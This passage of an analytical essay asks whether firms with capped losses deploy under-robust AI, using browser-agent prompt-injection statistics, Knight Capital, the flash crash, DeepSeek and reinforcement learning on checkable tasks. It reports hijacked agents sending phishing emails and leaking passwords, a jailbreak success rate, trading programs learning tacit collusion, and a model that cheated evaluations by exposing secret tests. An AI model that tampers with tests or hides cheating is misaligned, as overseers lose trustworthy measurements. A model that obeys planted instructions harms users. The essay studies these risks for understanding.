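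In August 2025, Anthropic reported that 23.6% of test attacks on its browser agent succeeded without special protections and 11.2% with them. It then offered the agent to 1,000 paying subscribers as a trial. By November, with a newer model and better protections, it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against an attacker who adapted to the defences, and it opened the agent to many more subscribers. Anthropic warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The tests differed, so the figures do not form a clean trend, but the company seems to have widened access as robustness improved. Shah would have predicted that, though he might not have predicted a public trial when 11.2% of attacks still succeeded.

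The results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack worked in 200 attempts when the model was a coding agent. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

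A low score may also reflect weak attacks more than a strong defence. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

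### Why agents could launch with less

A robotaxi failure may hurt a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, while a software agent's failure usually hurts its user, who has read or dismissed a warning. Agent developers can therefore expect fewer lawsuits and less public anger than robotaxi companies. But agent failures can also affect people other than the user, as when agents reached strangers' systems during tests in 2026.

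Many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible. A programmer can reject a bad change to the code or restore yesterday's version, but nobody can take back a collision. (Nobody can take back a leaked password either, which is partly why prompt injection worries security staff more than ordinary errors do.)

The third difference is that a person can often check a software agent's work before it takes effect. OpenAI and Anthropic built their browser agents to ask for approval before steps such as a purchase. But people stop paying attention to a machine that usually gets things right, as Uber discovered in Tempe. Checking also takes time, so users have a reason to check less as the agent improves.

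All of this lowers L, the developer's private loss in the cost-minimising formula, and developers launched correspondingly less robust products. Tesla did something similar when it put employees in its cars. Developers may be able to sell a product that is not robust enough to work alone by having a person work alongside it.

### Reliability over long tasks

Ordinary errors also limit what agents can do without supervision. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task correctly, assuming errors are independent and any error ruins the task.

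| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Attackers benefit from the same arithmetic. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Neither calculation is quite right in practice, because agents can correct their own mistakes and because failures cluster. In a test reported with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a single prompt injection worked 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, attackers would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63.0%. The model failed quickly in some places and resisted all hundred attempts in others.

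METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, measures ordinary reliability more directly. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a shorter 50% horizon (2 hours 42 minutes) but a longer 80% horizon (32 minutes), so which model was better depended on how often the user could tolerate failure.

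The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that if agents had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, their 80% horizon would be about a third of their 50% horizon. That would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured figure is 27 minutes. The gap suggests that the model fails at some fairly short tasks while completing some long ones, so a buyer who needs higher reliability is limited to shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

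Horizons have grown a great deal since. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that with its current tasks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that month that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. These estimates are very uncertain. METR's range for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, for example, ran from under two hours to over twenty. METR has also cautioned that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and it does not try to measure a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks and nearly flawless scoring. Nobody tries to trick the agent in these tests, so they measure reliability but provide almost no evidence about robustness.

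### Does safety slow adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalised Shah's expectation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from people adopting them, and argue that adoption is slow where mistakes are serious. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to test for every condition they might meet. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly spotting patients whom doctors were already treating.

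Developers face the same limit when they try to learn from deployment. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor called the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably the capability-reliability gap, and thought it was a major barrier to useful agents as well.

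The history of robotaxis supports their argument, but they acknowledge that regulation often enforces these limits, so slow adoption is not evidence that the market alone would demand safety. Software agents fit the argument less well, because developers released them without waiting for the gap to close.

More important for the 2020 dispute, a company that develops a general-purpose model can first sell it for uses where mistakes do the user little harm, such as drafting text or suggesting code, and spend the income on a more capable model. Hospitals and carmakers may hold back for years without slowing this down. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so a capable model that nobody trusts with anything important does limited harm. That seems right for a sepsis predictor but is less convincing for a coding agent, since the skill it uses for a low-stakes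 repair to a website could also help it break into one. The possible harm to people other than the user can grow with each new model even while the user still risks little.

### What a guarantee would take

Engineers know how to build things that have to work the first time, such as pacemakers and bridges. They first specify what the product must do in every situation that matters. They understand its parts and surroundings well enough to predict how it will behave. Then they test it and compare the results with their predictions, because a surprise means they have misunderstood something, even if it passed the test.

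This is very hard to apply to a general-purpose agent. Much of an agent's value comes from handling situations its developer never thought of, so nobody can write down what it should do in each one. A developer could instead specify only what it must not do, such as break the law, but nobody understands today's models well enough to predict that they will comply in unfamiliar conditions. Neither testing nor years of good service can show that they will. Millions of miles on city streets did not prepare Waymo's cars for closed freeway lanes, and a highly capable agent would face much larger changes.

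Carchidi, in *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, argues that the industry lowered its standards as deep learning took off. He uses "performance guarantee" to mean that a system does its advertised job well enough to need no regular supervision, which is weaker than a robustness guarantee. He cites a set of block-stacking puzzles on which Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, made no mistakes, while OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model from 2024, did worse as the puzzles got larger. But Fast Downward solves only problems that someone has written out in a formal language, so it is no substitute for a language model when customers want help with their email. It is therefore a little unfair to say that developers simply lowered their standards.

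Limited guarantees are possible even for agents. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere described a design called CaMeL that uses two models. One plans the task from the user's request alone, and the other reads the untrusted text but cannot take any action. Ordinary software enforces the plan and controls where data may go. Within those rules, hidden instructions cannot redirect the agent, though they can still corrupt what it reports. On a standard set of test tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

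The browser agents that OpenAI and Anthropic launched that year relied mainly on training, filters and requests for approval. Such a guarantee might have lowered their performance by more than seven points, because a browser agent often has to read a page before it can decide what to do next, which makes it hard to work from a plan fixed in advance. Both companies found plenty of users without offering the guarantee.

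## Whether algorithmic trading firms can cap their losses

The reader's own example in 2020 was an algorithmic trading company. Such a company carries no passengers and already measures everything it puts at risk in money, so it can limit its private loss more directly than a robotaxi operator can. Premise 2 should therefore hold for trading companies if it holds anywhere.

### How a trading firm limits a loss

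The simplest way for a firm to cap its losses is to limit how much of its money a model can trade. If a fund with $10 billion gives a model 2% of it, or $200 million, to buy shares and they all become worthless, the fund still has $9.8 billion.

Giving a trading model a fixed sum caps the fund's losses only if the model cannot borrow. Suppose the model has $200 million and a broker lends it four dollars for every dollar of its own, so that it holds $1 billion of shares. A 20% fall in the share price would wipe out the $200 million, and a 30% fall would also leave the fund owing the broker $100 million. The fund could avoid this debt by putting the model in a separate company with limited liability, but then the broker would bear the extra loss.

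Short selling (borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later) is also dangerous because a price can rise without limit. If the model sells $200 million of borrowed shares and their price triples, buying them back costs $600 million and the fund loses $400 million.

Trading firms use several kinds of limits to contain losses. A position limit restricts how much of an asset a trading model may hold, and an order limit restricts the size or price of each order. A stop-loss limit closes a position once it has lost a set amount, but this depends on finding a buyer in time. A fund that plans to sell a $200 million holding after a 10% fall expects to lose $20 million, but it loses $50 million if the best price it can get is 25% below the original.

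The software that enforces these limits is usually separate from the model. One program predicts prices, another turns the predictions into orders, and a third checks the orders before they reach the exchange. The checking program can be simple enough to test thoroughly even if nobody understands the model. Staff may also have a kill switch that disconnects the model from the market, although the firm still holds whatever the model has bought.

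### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. A software fault on 1 August 2012 wiped out most of its market value by the end of the next day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

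The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier stage of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

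In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without a working count, Power Peg kept trading after it had filled the orders. It processed only 212 customer orders that morning but made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

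Knight's staff had several chances to prevent this or stop it sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After trading started, engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system.

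Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unwanted trades were piling up, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring program, but the program did not display limits or send alerts, and it gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic control, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

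Limiting how much each trade can lose, as the reader in 2020 imagined, would not have saved Knight, because its average trade involved about 100 shares and lost about $115. Knight needed a limit on the total across all trades. It lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, so if the $2 million limit had worked and the percentage had been the same, it would have lost about $140,000.

Knight first reported a loss of $440 million before tax, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million. Knight's shares lost about 75% of their value within two days. That weekend, half a dozen investors led by the bank Jefferies provided about $400 million to keep the firm in business. Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013. The SEC also made Knight pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the failure had already cost it.

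Other traders were affected much less than Knight. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Some people got worse prices as a result, but others got better ones, since whenever Knight overpaid for a share, someone else sold at that price. Knight's own loss was therefore probably larger than the net harm to everyone else, contrary to the fear that a trading company would harm others more than itself.

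### The 2016 argument about trusting AI with money

Knight later came up in an argument about whether companies would let AI make important decisions. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had surveyed responses to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. To illustrate why owners might remove people from decisions, they used the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

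A person cannot approve each trade at the speed of algorithmic trading, and a trading program may do better if it is faster or can combine more kinds of information. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore expected financial firms to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, with little opportunity for anyone to vet the decisions. They expected the same in other high-stakes fields where rivals have to act fast, such as warfare. Once one side gives its systems more control, the others may feel they have to do the same.

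In an online discussion in 2016, the co-founder of a startup told Sotala that this misjudged how companies treat risk. The founder argued that investors and senior managers are terrified of risk because they suffer most when things go wrong. If an AI in charge of corporate strategy made a disastrous mistake, shareholders could hold the directors personally responsible, and the directors' insurer might refuse to pay because they had deliberately removed themselves from the decision. The founder expected companies to use AI for advice and leave decisions to people.

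The founder made an exception for businesses that can shift the costs of their mistakes to others. That exception is close to the reader's condition that losses be capped, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to.

Sotala asked whether algorithmic trading was a counterexample, since firms already trusted software with enormous sums, and cited Knight's loss. He also suggested that a company could treat an AI like a junior employee, giving it more responsibility as it proved itself. Shareholders and insurers might not consider that reckless, and a privately held company has no outside shareholders to satisfy.

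Another participant replied that firms watch trading models carefully and run separate risk controls. The sophisticated part of a trading system typically only predicts prices, and simpler code turns the predictions into trades. In this view, Knight's loss had nothing to do with AI, and a human trader could lose just as much by accidentally adding a few zeros to an order. Someone then objected that an opaque model might learn to get around a limit on trade size by splitting a large trade in two. The answer was that the people running the model would notice and correct it.

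This account seems right about how trading systems worked, but too confident that people would notice and correct a problem. Knight Capital's senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but the firm took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. Its order router wasn't designed to evade limits, yet its orders were so small that they would have passed almost any limit on order size. A limit on the firm's total position would catch both Knight's fault and a model that splits its trades. It might not catch a model that buys hundreds of different assets that would all fall together in a crisis, because someone has to decide how to add up those risks.

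The founder was right that shareholders punish mistakes, since Knight's shareholders lost most of their money. But the threat of punishment had not led Knight to connect a $2 million limit to its router.

### How much a leaky cap changes

A cap that sometimes fails should make a firm more careful than a perfect one would. Suppose a failure costs the firm C if the cap holds and U if it does not, and that the cap fails in a fraction q of cases. The expected private loss from a failure is then

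L = (1 − q)C + qU

In the earlier invented example, the firm with a $40 million cap spent $1 million on robustness, while a firm that stood to lose $1 billion spent $9 million. If the cap fails 5% of the time, L is $88 million and the firm should spend about $2 million. If it fails 20% of the time, L is $232 million and the firm should spend about $3.8 million. So even a cap that fails that often removes much of the reason to pay for robustness.

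These figures assume that the firm knows q, and Knight did not. Before the SEC's rule on trading limits took effect in 2011, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. In that review, Knight did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

That October, another part of the firm lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data to set prices. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

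A firm that wrongly trusts its cap will spend as little on robustness as a firm whose cap works, so whether the cap holds matters less for the incentive in premise 2 than one might expect. It matters a lot for premise 4, because a failed cap causes the kind of large, unexpected loss that might make the firm change course.

Some brokers still get these limits wrong. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists problems such as setting limits at unreasonable levels and failing to make sure that temporary changes are reversed. Some firms also rely on several separate controls without considering their total risk, which resembles one of Knight's mistakes.

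Even so, Knight's failure is weak evidence that losses can't be capped, because the firm had a suitable limit and never connected it. A firm that checks orders against its total position before sending them, and avoids debts and short sales that could cost it more than it set aside, can probably keep its trading losses close to a figure it chooses. The reader was right about the firm's own trading losses, although a limit on trades would not cap fines or lawsuits if the model's trades broke the law.

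### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the collapse to an unusually large sale in a market already nervous about European debt.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-Mini contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts in a similar earlier sale by the company had taken more than five hours.

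High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. As a group, they rarely hold more than three or four thousand, worth around $200 million at the time, so they began to sell once they had accumulated about 3,300. Soon they were mostly trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

All this activity made the selling program sell faster, because its pace depended on trading volume. If one contract changed hands ten times, it added ten to the volume and allowed the program to sell nearly one more. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which buyers returned.

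By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could decide whether it was safe to continue. The staff worried that the data were wrong, or that exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with unbalanced positions. Some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many firms reduced the amount they offered to buy or left the market completely.

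During the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Many of the sell orders were stop-loss orders that ordinary investors had placed to limit their losses. Some sellers were left with only token offers, which firms post far from the real price because the rules require them to quote a price. Shares changed hands for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000.

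Each firm that stopped trading during the flash crash was sensibly protecting itself. The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that one firm's withdrawal may not matter much, but that a crisis can develop if many withdraw together. In the invented example, a cap harmed other people because the firm spent less on robustness. Caps also did harm in the flash crash when they worked as intended, because many firms stopped trading together.

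The lasting damage was much smaller than $1 trillion. Most shares had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price still bore the loss.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records that identified the account behind each trade. They found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by selling ahead of slower traders when buyers were scarce. They also thought such crashes probably do little harm to the market's ability to allocate money and risk.

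### Rules before and after

| Date | Rule or failure |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | The SEC proposes that brokers must limit their trading risk |
| May 2010 | Flash crash |
| June 2010 | The SEC approves automatic pauses for shares in the S&P 500 |
| November 2010 | The SEC adopts the rule for brokers |
| July 2011 | Brokers have to start complying with most of the rule |
| August 2012 | Knight's failure |

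The SEC proposed *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) before either failure, and was particularly concerned about brokers that let customers trade directly on an exchange without any checks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be designed to block orders that would exceed preset limits on credit or capital, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Knight broke this rule, so its failure does not show what happens when regulators require nothing.

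Commercial pressure may not be the only reason trading firms cap their losses. Since 2011 the rule has required American brokers to have such caps, partly to protect everyone else. Firms would surely limit some losses without the rule, as the high-frequency traders did in 2010, but perhaps less strictly.

Safeguards for the whole market have a similarly mixed history. The exchange's five-second pause was in place before the flash crash and worked. Market-wide pauses for stocks also existed, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger them. After the crash, regulators added a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. A trading firm has little reason to pay for such a safeguard, because most of the benefit goes to others. An exchange has more reason to, because it loses business if traders do not trust its prices.

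### Trading programs that learn

The programs in 2010 and 2012 followed fairly simple instructions. Hall (2024) gave a speech, *Monsters in the deep*, as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In it, he used a thought experiment to consider what might happen in the future if neural networks chose and carried out trading strategies themselves.

Trading firms seemed cautious at the time. Hall cited a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money. It found that they used machine learning widely but mostly relied on simple methods such as logistic regression, the technique Shah had set aside in 2020. Hall understood that some firms used neural networks to find patterns, which they then put into more predictable programs. This fits the startup founder's view that firms avoid risks they do not understand.

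Hall worried that neural networks can change their output suddenly. Researchers had shown that a change too small for a person to see could make a network confidently mistake a picture of a panda for a gibbon. A slight movement in prices might likewise switch a trading model from buying to heavy selling, and its managers would struggle to tell whether it had made an error or found something important. Hall therefore wanted firms to have stop-loss limits and people with a kill switch.

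These limits could also cause trouble if many firms used them in the same way. Hall expected that firms might settle on similar models, which would all react to a shock by selling. Flash crashes have involved firms with fairly small positions, and he feared the same behaviour from programs with much larger ones.

He compared this with the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included Nobel laureates. It nearly collapsed in 1998 after a financial crisis in Russia, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The fund had left earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987, out of its calculations of how much it could lose. A limit set in advance can be badly wrong if the firm has underestimated how much prices can move.

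Hall also worried that a model might learn to profit from instability and therefore make a shock worse. A stop-loss limit would not stop such a model, because it would be making money. The firm might see no sign of the problem before a crisis, and during one it might see only unusually high profits.

Collusion raises the same problem. Hall described simulations by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which trading programs with private information learned by trial and error to maximize profit. Although nobody told the programs to cooperate, in some conditions they earned almost as much as they would have in a full cartel.

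In markets with little random noise, the programs learned what economists call price-trigger strategies. Each program trades with restraint unless a price move suggests that another is trading aggressively, in which case it does the same. Suppose two programs each earn $3 million a day through restraint but only $1 million when they compete. One of them could earn $5 million on a single day by trading aggressively, but the other would compete from then on. Over ten days, the program that traded aggressively first would earn $14 million, compared with $30 million if both had kept to restraint. A program can learn restraint from its profits alone, without any concept of a cartel.

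In noisier markets, where it is harder to infer from prices what the other programs are doing, the programs reached a similar result by becoming too cautious. Either way, prices reflected less information and trading became harder for others. The simulation does not show that real trading programs collude, but it does show that a program can do its job well by the firm's own measure at other people's expense.

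A trading firm has a good commercial reason to find and fix behaviour that loses money, but much less reason to look for harmful behaviour that makes money. Its reason to look for the second kind comes mostly from the law. Hall noted that British regulators already hold managers responsible for their programs, and suggested training models to follow the regulators' rulebook. He added that firms would have to test whether a model had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught.

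So far the losses to others have been modest. Prices recovered quickly after the flash crash, and some traders gained from Knight's mistakes. The losses stayed small because exchanges paused trading and cancelled trades, and because the programs could do little except buy and sell, not because of firms' caps. A more capable system might be able to cause harm in other ways.

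## Whether work with capped losses can lead to transformative AI

Shah doubted premise 3, that work in a business with capped losses can lead to transformative AI, because he could not see how a trading program would change the world that much. He thought this would require the program to become a superintelligence and its makers to misjudge it badly.

### Trading profit as a training signal

A trading company has some reason to want a very general system. Share prices depend on inventions, elections, wars and harvests, so a program that understood these better than other traders do could earn a fortune. The company can also use its profit as a reward, which it can measure exactly.

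But profit is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose a strategy earns 0.05% a day on average, but its daily result typically differs from that by about 1%. After n days, the measured average is uncertain by about 1/√n percent, so the company needs 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, before a true gain of 0.05% is twice the uncertainty. It can test the strategy on past prices instead, but there is only one price history, and a complex model can easily memorise chance patterns in it.

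A firm that makes thousands of trades a day learns much faster. Its profits depend mostly on price movements over seconds or minutes, and predicting those probably requires speed and statistics more than knowledge of elections. Trading therefore gives a model plenty of feedback on narrow skills but very little on broad ones. The reward for further improvement also shrinks as a firm grows, because large orders move prices against whoever places them. These points support Shah's position, though a trading company could still train a general system on something other than trades.

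### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng used AI to trade at a hedge fund before he founded the AI developer DeepSeek. The fund, High-Flyer, is a Chinese firm that he co-founded in 2015 and that trades using mathematical models. By 2021 it managed 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) describes how Liang used AI to predict market trends and began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021. He started DeepSeek in 2023, and its language model R1 set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025.

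The trading business supplied most of what DeepSeek needed. Liang said that the money came from High-Flyer's research budget, according to The Edge Singapore, and DeepSeek also used 10,000 Nvidia chips that High-Flyer had acquired before the United States restricted their export. The head of Scale AI, an American company, claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 newer chips, but ThePrint noted that he gave no evidence. DeepSeek itself began as Fire-Flyer, the fund's deep-learning research branch, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. Liang recruited mainly young researchers in China, while rival laboratories spent heavily on people returning from abroad, according to the introduction to a translated interview by Yu.

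DeepSeek's models gained their abilities from training on text and code. Trading profit was never their training signal, and High-Flyer did not develop them by improving a trading program. The fund's engineers presumably learned a good deal about running thousands of chips together, which would have helped.

The trading business didn't need DeepSeek either. In Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang explained the move into language models by saying "we want to do this and we have the ability to do this". That sounds more like a founder's ambition than a calculation of trading profits. High-Flyer is therefore a poor example of commercial pressure "alone", if that means no other motive was involved. It is a better example of how a business with limited losses can fund someone's wish to build general AI.

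High-Flyer could keep its chips and remain DeepSeek's sole backer despite its funds' heavy losses, because much of the loss on a fund's investments falls on its clients, while the manager loses fees. After the losses, High-Flyer told investors that it felt "deeply guilty" and stopped taking new money, and its assets shrank to around 60 billion yuan. Its funds then returned 56.6% on average in 2025, which may have earned the firm over $700 million in fees, according to an estimate in FX Leaders' *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Hedge Fund Soars 57% in 2025*.

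A trading firm's profits could take DeepSeek close to the leading developers, but they may no longer be enough to keep it there. Caproasia's *China AI Startup DeepSeek to Raise $7.4 Billion* reports a plan to bring in outside investors, and the sum is about ten times those estimated fees. Keeping up with the leading developers therefore seems to require outside investment.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*).

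CAISI had tested the robustness of three DeepSeek models the year before. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

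The US Commerce Secretary presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the US government had a stake in the outcome. But choosing tests that favoured American companies would probably not explain a gap as large as 94% against 8%.

CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Anyone who downloads a model runs it on their own machines and suffers most of the harm if somebody hijacks it. DeepSeek therefore reached many users with weak robustness, much as we would expect if premise 2 were true, although the cap on its losses came from how it distributed the models and had nothing to do with trading.

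### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by a method that leading developers now use for most of their models, *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*. It satisfies the reader's training-signal condition far better than trading does. A developer starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and repeats these steps:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths question with a known solution or a program that has to pass a set of tests.
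2. Have the model attempt the problem several times.
3. Run a grading program that gives each attempt a reward, r, of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

In a simple version, the size of the adjustment for attempt i depends on

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward for all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems at the edge of what the model can do.

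A grading program can score an answer in minutes, whereas the invented trading strategy needed six years, and luck affects the result much less. The skills are also more widely useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train largely by this method to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example closer to research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results, models' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later.

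At first sight, the training also meets the capped-loss condition, because the model makes its attempts in an isolated environment, where a failure usually wastes only computing time. So the reader's two conditions, which seemed to describe a small part of finance in 2020, now describe much of the work that makes leading models more capable.

### When the signal departs from value

A grading program checks whether code passes its tests, but code can pass them without being good. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

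METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

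| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Other test results and the long-term trend led it to think Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. It also cautioned that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

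METR was testing Sol rather than training it, but the same thing can happen in training, where a grading program that misses a cheat rewards it in full. Suppose a third attempt at the earlier problem passes by tampering with the tests. The average reward rises to 0.375 and all three passing attempts get +0.625, so training reinforces the tampering as much as the honest solutions.

Shah reasonably answers that customers want code that works and will not keep paying for code that only fools the tests, so a developer has a commercial reason to train the cheating out. But this reason is strongest for cheating that customers or staff notice. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see and that OpenAI reported it, but warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. A developer that looked only at sales might not be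 able to tell whether a model had stopped cheating or had learned to hide it.

### Research inside the laboratory

An AI that does AI research could lead to transformative AI much more directly than a trading program could. Karnofsky's test about doing the work of human scientists could apply to it, since the transformative technology it develops could be a better AI.

Using a model this way counts as deployment in Shah's sense, even though the laboratory has no outside customer. Its own researchers decide how reliable the model must be, and they can tolerate many mistakes if the mistakes are easy to spot.

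OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on this in September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher by usage ran agents that would cost an outside customer more than $600 a day.

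eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and called its measurements preliminary.

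Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic rated its work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls Claude "leading", it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it was fully autonomous.

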